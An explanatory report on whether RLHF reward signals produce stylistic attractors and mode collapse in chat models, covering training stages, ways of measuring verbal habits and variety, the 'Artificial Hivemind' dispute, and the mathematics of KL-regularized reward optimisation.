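# Whether RLHF reward signals produce stylistic attractors in chat models, and how to test for them

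## What are stylistic attractors, and where in training could a reward create them?

A stylistic attractor is a word, phrase, format or manner that a language model uses repeatedly across many prompts, more often than a stated baseline and more often than the context calls for. This report covers chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose long-time users come to recognize these patterns. Chat models answer written requests one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

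The lighthouse is among the best-documented stylistic attractors. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for a story, giving each model five bare wordings of the request 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% contained the name "Elias", and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The public noticed the name too, and 404 Media reported that searches for its full form, "Elias Thorne", spiked in early 2026.

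The em dash is better known, but the evidence on it is less clear. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models and found rates from zero (two Llama models) to 10.62 per 1,000 words (GPT-4.1). Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so whether GPT-4.1 overuses the dash depends on which writers it is compared with.

Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* also shows changes in layout, comparing answers from three open models before and after training on preferences. Before this training, the answers tend to be a single block of prose. Afterwards, they keep the same facts but open with a definition and continue in headings and numbered lists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on human or AI preferences, may have created this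 habit, but a chat model goes through many other steps before it reaches users, and most of them can also affect style.

### How a chat model is made

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Other developers use variations on this recipe and mostly publish less of theirs.

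In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it for Olmo 3. This produces a base model, which continues a text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. It can reproduce whatever is common in its training text. Freeburg's theory is that the em dash comes from markdown, a plain-text notation for headings and lists in which dashes mark boundaries. Much of the best-organised text on the web uses markdown, and on this theory the em dash is what remains of it when a model has to write prose. The direct evidence is thin. A base version of Llama 3.1 produced four em dashes in 8,186 words. Base models may also have seen more than ordinary text. Olmo 3's pre-training was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning, so a habit in such a base model may already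 come from chat-like text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers, including their style, so if another chat model wrote the examples, it picks up that model's mannerisms too. SFT doesn't compare one answer with another. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), for example, stored its SFT data as single responses and its preference data as pairs. Single responses can teach a model that answers often have a certain style, but the model needs pairs to learn that one style is preferred to another.

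Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or an AI judge has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. These labels reflect the judges' tastes. Average users prefer longer answers, as Lambert notes, because they seem more thorough. But the data can also favor a style even if no judge likes it. If a strong model wrote most of the chosen answers and a weak one wrote most of the rejected ones, every verbal difference between the two models correlates with the label. Developers can counteract the preference for length, as Ettinger and colleagues did by adjusting the lengths in one of their preference sets to encourage concise replies.

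A reward model turns the pairs into a score. It is usually a language model itself, and in the standard form its training fits the equation

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ the chosen answer, y₂ the rejected one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in the equation separates quality from manner. Any feature that helps to predict the label can earn points. The reward model also brings leanings from its own pre-training, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues. Among the single tokens that scored highest were "Wonder", "sonder" and "Possibility" for a reward model built on Gemma, and "LOVE", "LIFE" and "imagination" for one built on Llama. A high score for a lone word need not carry over to whole answers, but the raters are evidently not the only possible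 source of a reward's tastes.

During reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers and shifts towards those that score well. The Olmo 3 runs in *WildTrace* (2026) use groups of eight answers per prompt and rate each answer against the others in its group. Suppose the two highest-scoring answers in a group both open with "Great question". The update raises the probability of everything in those answers, including the opening, whether or not it contributed to the score. Over thousands of prompts, chance associations between a phrase and a high score tend to cancel out, while consistent ones accumulate. A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model that training started from, limits how far this can go.

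Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling loop. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. As *Rewriting or Reweighting?* points out, its objective still comes from preferences, so DPO counts as RLHF in the broad sense.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program instead checks whether the answer is right, for example by comparing a sum with the known result. The reward doesn't depend on style unless the checker requires a particular format, but training can still reinforce a phrase that regularly accompanies correct solutions. However, the stage that Olmo 3's developers describe as RLVR also covers general chat, including domains where no program can verify the answer.

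After training, two influences on style remain. One is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's words. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used a system prompt to make three models cold and impersonal. Over the first 33 turns of conversation, the models' empathic language fell by 2.6 to 3.2 points on a seven-point scale, although their weights had not changed. A quirk in a commercial product may come from a hidden system prompt.

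Temperature controls the last step, the random draw of each token. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the chance of drawing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidate words have chances of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the likelier word rises to nearly 99% at T = 0.5 and drops to 75% at T = 2. A low temperature can therefore make any model look repetitive, but it does not explain all repetition. In the 2022 essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*, raising the temperature of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to 1.4 barely changed its stock answer to an odd question ("are bugs real?"), and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

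### Four phenomena that are easy to run together

The complaint that chat models "all sound the same" can mean several things. To distinguish them, suppose some models each answer a dozen everyday prompts a hundred times.

Model A, a hypothetical model, names every dog Biscuit, sets every holiday in Lisbon and always recommends leek soup. Its answers to any one prompt barely vary, but nothing recurs across different prompts. This is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs for one prompt concentrate on a few of the answers it could give. Real models come close. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude a hundred times to name a spaceship pilot for a novel and got "Kira Voss" 31 times and "Kira Vance" 19 times. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that when the character was a software developer instead, the answer was "Marcus Chen" every time.

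Model B comes up with a hundred different dogs, holidays and soups, but closes nearly every answer with "and that makes all the difference". It has a stylistic attractor, but its content has not collapsed, so a test that counted only distinct ideas would miss the attractor. Calling the closing line a habit requires a baseline. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) uses a simple one, dividing the rate of a feature in the model's output by its rate in human text. *Antislop* (2025) also compared model output with human writing, and found "flickered" among the 120 most over-represented words in 98.5% of 67 models.

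Convergence across models means that different models give similar answers, even if each model's own answers are varied. Suppose models C and D draw dogs' names from the same list of fifty, in the same proportions, and do the same for soups and holidays. Neither has a tic, but nobody could tell their answers apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that real models converge a good deal. When 25 models answered each query 50 times, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They too found concentration, with time compared to a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 models. But they argue that much of the similarity measured in the earlier work arises because the answers respond to the same prompt. No one had collected human answers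 for comparison either, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well choose a river too.

Model E writes like a decent newspaper, with no more tics than a newspaper has. If it is given a page of pirate talk to continue, the pirate style gradually fades, and after ten paragraphs the model is writing like a newspaper again. This style is an attractor in the strict sense used in the study of dynamical systems, a state that a process returns to after something pushes it away. Model B may well lack this property, since it might drop its closing line permanently after being told to once.

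Reani and colleagues looked for such a return over 100 turns. They scored the distance between a sarcastic persona and the same model's default manner. Between the early and late turns, it shrank from 2.78 to 1.16 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 2.84 to 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.80 to 3.65). The cold persona grew warmer in all three models. This is good evidence of drift but weaker evidence of a pull toward the default, since an instruction whose effect fades over a long conversation would produce the same curve. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports a more direct test. Its author changed words in the middle of text-davinci-002's answer and let the model continue, and the text usually returned to almost the same ending.

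Models can have strict attractors without resembling each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of one model debate each other for up to twenty turns, and each model's debates ended in their own region of a numerical map of meaning and style. Strict attractors may not require a reward, either. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models paraphrase their own paraphrases fifteen times, and the text came to alternate between two forms, even when the prompt or the model changed from round to round. They attribute this to models reinforcing their own preferred wordings. Every model they list had already had chat training, so their result does not establish what that training contributed.

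### The causal claim

A reward produces a style if changing only that reward changes how often the style appears. Let A(r) be the share of answers that show the style after training on reward r. The claim is then that A(r) differs from A(r′), where r′ is a specified alternative reward and both runs use the same starting model, prompts, amount of training, system prompt and temperature.

Much of the purported evidence falls short of this. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), on the "not X, but Y" construction, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the habit. As empirical support, it cites Juzek and Ward's study of words like "delve", but acknowledges that they left the question open. *Mysteries of mode collapse* is a stronger warning. Its original title blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, and over several months the author told dozens of people this without anyone objecting.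 Credible sources then told the author that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, so the explanation was wrong, though the observations still held.

Even counts from the training data don't settle whether the reward is responsible. In the Olmo 3 training sets, Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of their eleven words in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The rise is suggestive, but they counted only the accepted answers in the preference pairs. If the rejected answers contained the words just as often, the preference signal would not favor those words. The stages also differ in many ways besides the reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) locates the main loss of variety at SFT in one Olmo 3 line and at DPO in another.

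It helps to break the claim into three links, because each can fail while the others hold.

The reward has to favour the feature. The cleanest check is to compare the scores of a minimal pair, two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. But a minimal pair can miss an indirect effect. For example, if a reward favours longer answers, the policy might learn to add closing summaries because they are an easy way to add length. A summary wouldn't raise the score when length is held equal, but the summaries would disappear without the length bonus, so by the definition above the reward produced them.

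A reward that favours a stylistic feature creates an attractor only if training amplifies that feature. Reinforcement learning can't amplify a phrase that the policy never produces, even if the reward favours it. If all eight answers in a group already contain the phrase, it gives none of them an advantage over the others. The KL penalty for using the phrase more often may also be larger than the reward it adds.

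Finally, the feature has to spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. For example, a warm sign-off rewarded in customer-service chats becomes a stylistic attractor only if it also appears elsewhere, such as after a proof or a bug report. *Mysteries of mode collapse* gives a second-hand account of such spread from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model began with, it ended up at a wedding party, and at least once it got there by breaking off the story and starting an unrelated one. The tests used only prompts from a fiction dataset, and the anecdote includes no second run with a different reward.

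## How can a verbal habit or a loss of variety be measured?

The causal claim compares A(r), the share of answers that show a style, under two different rewards. There are other ways to count a habit, and the choice matters because preference training can make answers longer, which alone can make a habit seem to grow or shrink.

### Counting a habit

The rate per 1,000 words is the number of times a feature occurs divided by the number of words, times 1,000. The share of answers is the proportion that contain the feature at least once. The baseline ratio is either figure for the model divided by the same figure for comparison text, such as human writing or a base model's output.

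Suppose a model ends every answer with "I hope this helps". If its answers are 100 words long, the phrase appears 10 times per 1,000 words. If training lengthens the answers to 500 words, the rate falls to 2 per 1,000, although the model still ends every answer the same way.

Length distorts the share of answers that contain a given word, but in the opposite direction. If the word turns up at random once per 1,000 words, the chance that an answer of n words contains it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 9.5% for 100 words and 39.4% for 500, so a model whose answers only became longer would seem to have developed a habit of using the word.

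Dividing a model's figure by a baseline doesn't remove these distortions. Suppose people write 100-word answers and a model writes 500-word answers. If both use a randomly placed word once per 1,000 words on average, the share of answers containing it is 4.1 times as high for the model. If both end every answer with the same sign-off, the model's rate per word is 0.2 times the human rate. The share of answers therefore suits openings and closings, and the rate suits words that can occur anywhere. Comparing answers of similar length also helps, but a test of the causal claim should report the figure without length matching as well, since a reward for length can produce a habit indirectly.

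Ratios are also unstable when the feature is rare in the baseline. If a model uses a phrase 100 times per million words and a million words of human text contain it twice, the ratio is 50. If the human text contained it only once, the ratio would be 100, and if the phrase never appeared there, the ratio would be undefined.

The choice of human text can matter even more. In Freeburg's counts, the ratio for GPT-4.1's em dashes ranges from 0.6 to 32, depending on which human essay is the baseline. If the human text is recent, chatbots may also have written some of it. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and a model uses it 500 times, a ratio of 50. If the model wrote 20% of the supposedly human text, the baseline rises to 108 and the ratio drops to 4.6. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but did not use them as a baseline because they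 suspected that language models had written most of them.

Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is mostly free of chatbot writing, but it may not match the task. A published novel differs from what most people would write in response to a one-line request for a story. Researchers should therefore either use pre-chatbot text of the same genre, or collect new answers to the same prompts from people and check that they wrote the answers themselves.

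A base-model baseline is meant to show what the later training added. But a base model needs a special prompt to answer a request at all, and that prompt also affects its style.

### Measuring variety

Suppose two models each respond four times to "Describe time in four words". One produces the "river set": "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water", "Our days run downstream" and "Each moment drifts seaward". The other produces the "mixed set": "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a weaver" and "Time is a candle". The river set expresses the same idea in different words each time, while the mixed set repeats the phrase "Time is a" but changes the idea.

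| Measure | River set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Distinct word pairs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean pairwise distance (assumed) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1 | 4 |
| Branching factor | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. The mixed set has 16 words, of which 7 are different, so its score for single words is 7/16. This measure counts synonyms as variety. It also tends to fall as the amount of text grows. For example, adding "Time is a clock" to the mixed set introduces a fifth idea but lowers the score to 8/20.

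Mean pairwise distance is meant to measure how much a set of answers varies in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. The table uses an assumed similarity of 0.9 for every pair in the river set and 0.7 for every pair in the mixed set. The main drawback is that an average hides how the distances are distributed. Ten answers have a mean distance of 0.2 if nine are identical and one is completely unrelated, but also if all ten are mild variations, each 0.2 from the others.

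The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n answers. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

which is 1 for identical answers and n for completely unrelated ones. The mixed set has one eigenvalue of 0.775 and three of 0.075, which gives 2.2. The score separates the two groups of ten answers above (1.4 for the group with one outlier and 2.4 for the other), but it depends on the embedding as much as the mean distance does. A reader would count four ideas in the mixed set, and the score is lower only because answers with the same subject and sentence shape have similar embeddings.

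Entropy can measure variety without embeddings. A person or a model sorts the answers by idea, and if pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The effective number of ideas is exp(H). It is 4 for four equally common ideas, but about 1.2 if 97 answers out of 100 share one idea and the other three answers each have a different one. The result depends on how finely the labeler sorts, so merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower it.

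The branching factor applies the same formula to the model's choice of each next token and averages over the answer. If each word is one token, the river set has one four-way choice at the first word, and the mixed set has one at the last. Both average (4 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/4), or about 1.4, even though they differ completely in variety of meaning. Small changes in this number compound over long answers. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 1.5 corresponds to about 3,300 equally likely texts, and 1.4 to about 840.

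Moving from the river set to the mixed set reduces the variety of words and increases the variety of meaning. Training could cause a shift in either direction. A reward that penalized repeated phrases could produce many rewordings of one idea, while a reward for a fixed format could make the wording uniform without changing the variety of ideas. Embeddings don't cleanly separate variety of wording from variety of meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content. It still did worse than human raters, and its accuracy dropped on texts chosen so that variety of form didn't predict variety of content.

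### Valid answers that a model rarely gives

None of these measures shows how varied the answers could have been. For some prompts, that maximum is known because there is a complete list of valid answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to define two quantities. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to valid answers. Diversity is exp(H)/|V|, where H is the entropy among the valid answers and |V| is the number of valid answers. If a model asked to name a random US state says "California" half the time and "Texas" the other half, its validity is 1 and its diversity is 2/50, or 0.04.

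One explanation for low diversity is that the next-token probabilities have two faults. The first is poor order calibration, in which some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. The second is poor shape calibration, in which a few valid tokens have nearly all the probability and the other valid tokens lie in a long tail with many invalid ones.

Raising the temperature often fails to restore variety because much of the probability goes to the many invalid tokens in the tail. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 98%, nine other valid tokens together have 0.9%, and 11,000 invalid tokens together have the remaining 1.1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the combined probability of the nine other valid tokens to only 2.3%, while that of the invalid tokens rises to 90%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked an Olmo 3 chat model for random digits.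 Higher temperatures moved some probability to rare valid sequences and much more to invalid output.

In a test of order calibration, Qwen3.5-35B continued a story from each of many candidate tokens, and a judge model rated the results. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. Restricting the first two tokens to those the judge had approved raised an embedding-based measure of diversity to 0.40, compared with 0.25 with no filter and 0.33 with the best ordinary filter, although the results varied widely. For US states, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B had the order right. Keeping exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones gave full validity and full diversity, so only the shape of its probability distribution was wrong.

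They also prove that the losses compound. Let m be the number of positions in an answer where more than one token is valid. If token probabilities fall geometrically with rank and the valid tokens rank first, a model that almost never gives an invalid answer can have a diversity of at most about 2⁻ᵐ, which is below 0.1% for ten such positions.

This approach treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which makes sense for digits and states but less sense for story openings. It also locates the fault in the finished model's probabilities without showing which training caused it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training each contribute.

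### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

For most open-ended requests, nobody can list the valid answers, so researchers need something else to compare a model's answers with. The argument over *Artificial Hivemind* is largely about what that should be.

The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and tested models on 100 of them, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success. They ran more than 70 models at a temperature of 1.0 and report 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Two Qwen models, which share a developer, produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3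 and GPT-4o have different developers, so it is more striking that both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

The study does not show that preference training caused any of this. It states that the cause has not been established and leaves the comparison with base models to future work.

Schaeffer and colleagues published their reanalysis in September 2026. They collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models and used answers from 43 models that the original authors had shared with them. In the new data, the average similarity within a model was 0.805. The two teams agree on the basic measurement but disagree about what such numbers mean.

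One disagreement concerns the original paper's best-known figure, which plots metaphors for time and seems to show two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The plot reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, and in the new data two dimensions preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. In the original paper's data, 90.2% of the answers used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% something woven. The river metaphor therefore does dominate, though the second cluster is largely an illusion.

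The effective number of comparisons in the new answers was 6.2, but 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors, and nearly all of these came from a few models. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9. Time was also a favorable example for the original argument, because it had the highest similarity within models of the twelve topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

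A more serious disagreement concerns the null, the value a measure would take if the supposed effect were absent. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarities with those between answers to unrelated prompts, which all fell between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had more oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them.

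Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. When a clustering algorithm identified the ideas, the median similarity was 0.72, and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When Claude Fable 5 identified them, the median was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. An answer that uses a river metaphor and one that uses a thief metaphor can therefore score above 0.8, the threshold that the original paper treats as a sign of convergence.

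Some of the effect survives this stricter null. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, which is 1.9 or 3.1 times the share among the different-idea pairs, depending on who or what identified the ideas. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the paper's text describes the 61.2% as a share of pairs, while the chart it summarizes appears to count prompts by their average similarity, which can give a different percentage. The null may also be too strict because it consists of model answers. If all models share a style when they write on a given topic, that style raises the similarity of the null pairs and hides part of the effect.

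The 50 most similar answers came from about eight models, which is evidence that models are hard to tell apart, but this count also lacks a human baseline. All 50 answers could come from a single model if each model wrote in its own way, and they would come from about 22 models if they were drawn at random from all the answers. Nobody has measured how many writers would appear among the 50 most similar answers if 25 different people each answered the prompt 50 times.

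The teams also disagree about the remedy. *Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the top token's. Answers remained similar, and the paper concluded that a general solution had to come from training. It also paraphrased prompts and still found identical phrases in the answers, but it did not try prompts designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on twelve topics and all 15 models. The most effective rewording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank uses a formula like the Vendi score's but measures how many directions the answers spread in, regardless of how far they spread.

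The gain in ideas was much less clear. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeler could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not check the quality of the answers. Their results show that a prompt can increase measured variety without retraining, but they don't rule out training as a cause of the lack of variety under the plain prompt, since a prompt may offset an effect of training. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* does not cite the reanalysis.

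### What would be a fair null?

For the claim that models are less varied than people, a fair baseline is a set of human answers to the same prompts, with the same instructions and similar lengths, scored the same way.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the variety of model and human answers using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the collision probability is Σ pᵢ². Suppose 50% of people compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a candle, while a model makes these comparisons 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The collision probability is 0.38 for the people and 0.66 for the model. Dividing the model's value by the people's gives a ratio of 1.7, and any ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat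 one another.

Skobelev and colleagues had four small chat models answer survey questions as members of demographic groups, and compared their answers with those of real respondents from the same groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to the human level. The same four models then wrote programs, which the researchers compared by structure because exact matches are rare. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than the human programmers and both Gemma models less varied. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so mistakes may have added to the models' variety. Still, a chat model's answers are not always less varied than people's.

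Even a perfect human baseline is the wrong comparison for testing whether rewards change a model's style. Suppose a model's collision ratio is 0.6 before preference training and 1.0 afterwards. The model now matches people exactly on this measure, but training has cut its effective number of choices by 40%. Researchers would have to compare the model with a copy trained in the same way on a different reward to find out whether the reward was responsible.

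## Why would optimising a reward narrow what a model writes?

A short formula gives the policy that the standard form of preference training would produce if it worked perfectly. One can use it to calculate A(r), the share of answers that show a style under reward r, without training anything. The formula shows how a model could develop a strong habit even if raters barely care about it. It also shows that a reward can leave the variety among good answers unchanged.

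### The best possible policy

Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward, usually a reward model's score. E is the average over the answers that the policy writes. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy responds to x with y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, which is usually the model as it was when this stage of training began. β is a positive number that sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is

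KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy moves probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and the policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

To find the best policy, define a new distribution,

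π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. After substituting that into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

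In words, the optimum takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score cancels in Z. The formula divides these differences by β before exponentiating them, so a small β greatly magnifies their effect. DPO uses a rearranged version of the same formula.

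### From a slight preference to a frequent habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one has a closing summary, and they choose the one with the summary five times out of nine. The odds in its favour are then 5 to 4, or 1.25. In the standard equation for training a reward model, these odds equal the exponential of the difference between the two answers' scores. The summary therefore adds ln 1.25, or about 0.223, to an answer's score.

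At the optimum, the odds that an answer has a closing summary are exp(0.223/β) times the odds in the reference model. If 1% of the reference model's answers have one, its odds are 1 to 99.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 8.6% |
| 0.05 | 87 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 70,000 | 99.9% |

The raters have the same slight preference for the summary in every row, but the summary can stay rare or appear in almost every answer, depending on β. The share rises so abruptly because halving β squares the multiplier.

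The penalty also explains why the share stops at 47% when β is 0.05. Adding a summary to every answer would raise the average reward by 0.221, but the penalty would be 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.230, so the policy would do worse than the untrained model. At 47%, the gain is 0.102 and the penalty is 0.073.

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' odds exactly, that it adds 0.223 for a summary on every prompt, and that answers with and without summaries otherwise score alike. If summaries mostly come at the end of rambling answers that score badly, their share will rise less. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two developers who use the same β with differently scaled rewards restrain their models by different amounts.

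The remaining assumption, that training reaches the optimum, is doubtful in practice. There are too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways of doing this and found that three give biased gradients, which on average push the policy in a different direction from the true penalty. One of the three is the usual method in GRPO, a popular algorithm that rates answers in groups. In another of the three, the penalty's average push is exactly zero, so β provides no systematic restraint. These experiments trained models on reasoning tasks rather than on preferences, but the algebra doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. A published β is therefore an unreliable guide to how far a model has moved.

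### What happens among good answers

The closing summary shows how a habit can spread. For mode collapse, the most thorough analysis comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They compare any two answers y₁ and y₂ at the optimum. The normalising term Z cancels, which leaves

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

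If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their reward scores alone determine how much more often the optimal model gives one than the other. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river, a thief, a weaver and a candle equally often, and the reward model scores these 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. With β at 0.05, the optimal model uses them 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time, and the effective number of ideas falls from 4 to 2.6. With β at 0.01, it uses the river over 99% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and point out that a score gap of 0.1 then makes the better-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

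A reward model will rarely give two different poems exactly the same score, even if readers like them equally. Some of the difference in scores will be error. If the KL penalty coefficient β is small, optimisation can still make the model write the higher-scoring poem almost every time, so it can lose variety even when readers have no preference.

If two answers earn exactly the same reward, however, the last term of the equation is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A model that wrote "river" fifteen times as often as "thief" will still do so after training. Ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0.

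GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. A good answer that was rare and stays rare doesn't meet that standard, even though training hasn't made the good answers any less varied. The result explains why optimising a reward fails to restore variety that the reference model lacked, but not why variety among equally rewarded answers would shrink.

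When both the scores and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely at the optimum. In one of their examples, the reference model gives the first answer 6.7 times as often as the second, but the first scores 0.75 and the second 1.0. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β is 0.132, with the first more likely at higher values and the second at lower ones. For the closing summary, the crossover is at a β of 0.049, where half of all answers would contain one.

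GX-Chen and colleagues also reject the common explanation that reverse KL, the usual penalty, causes the loss of variety. Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Textbooks associate reverse KL with concentrating on one peak of a distribution and forward KL with covering all of them. That holds when the fitted model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, but a language model is far more flexible. With either penalty, the optimum can have one peak or several, and answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

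### How well do the experiments fit?

In their simplest test with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training at several values of β, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of them settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

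This is more collapse than the formula predicts. Because the rewards were tied, the optimum would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s and would not have made 2 the only answer in any run. Something about the training process must have added to the collapse.

The paper's chat experiment shows less collapse than its title might suggest. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users, using scores from a reward model. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, the model gave an average of 4.01 clearly different answers before training, 3.96 after training with GRPO, and 3.88 after training with a similar algorithm. These changes are well within the margin of error of about 0.25. An embedding-based measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while a measure of variety in word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. A single small model is limited evidence, but it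 shows that optimising a reward need not cause a dramatic loss of variety.

They also propose fixing this by changing the reward so that the optimal policy gives varied answers. Every answer above a chosen quality threshold receives a bonus if the reference model rarely gives it, just large enough to make all the good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. In the chat experiment, the better of two versions raised the number of different answers to 4.62.

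### Possible answers and probable ones

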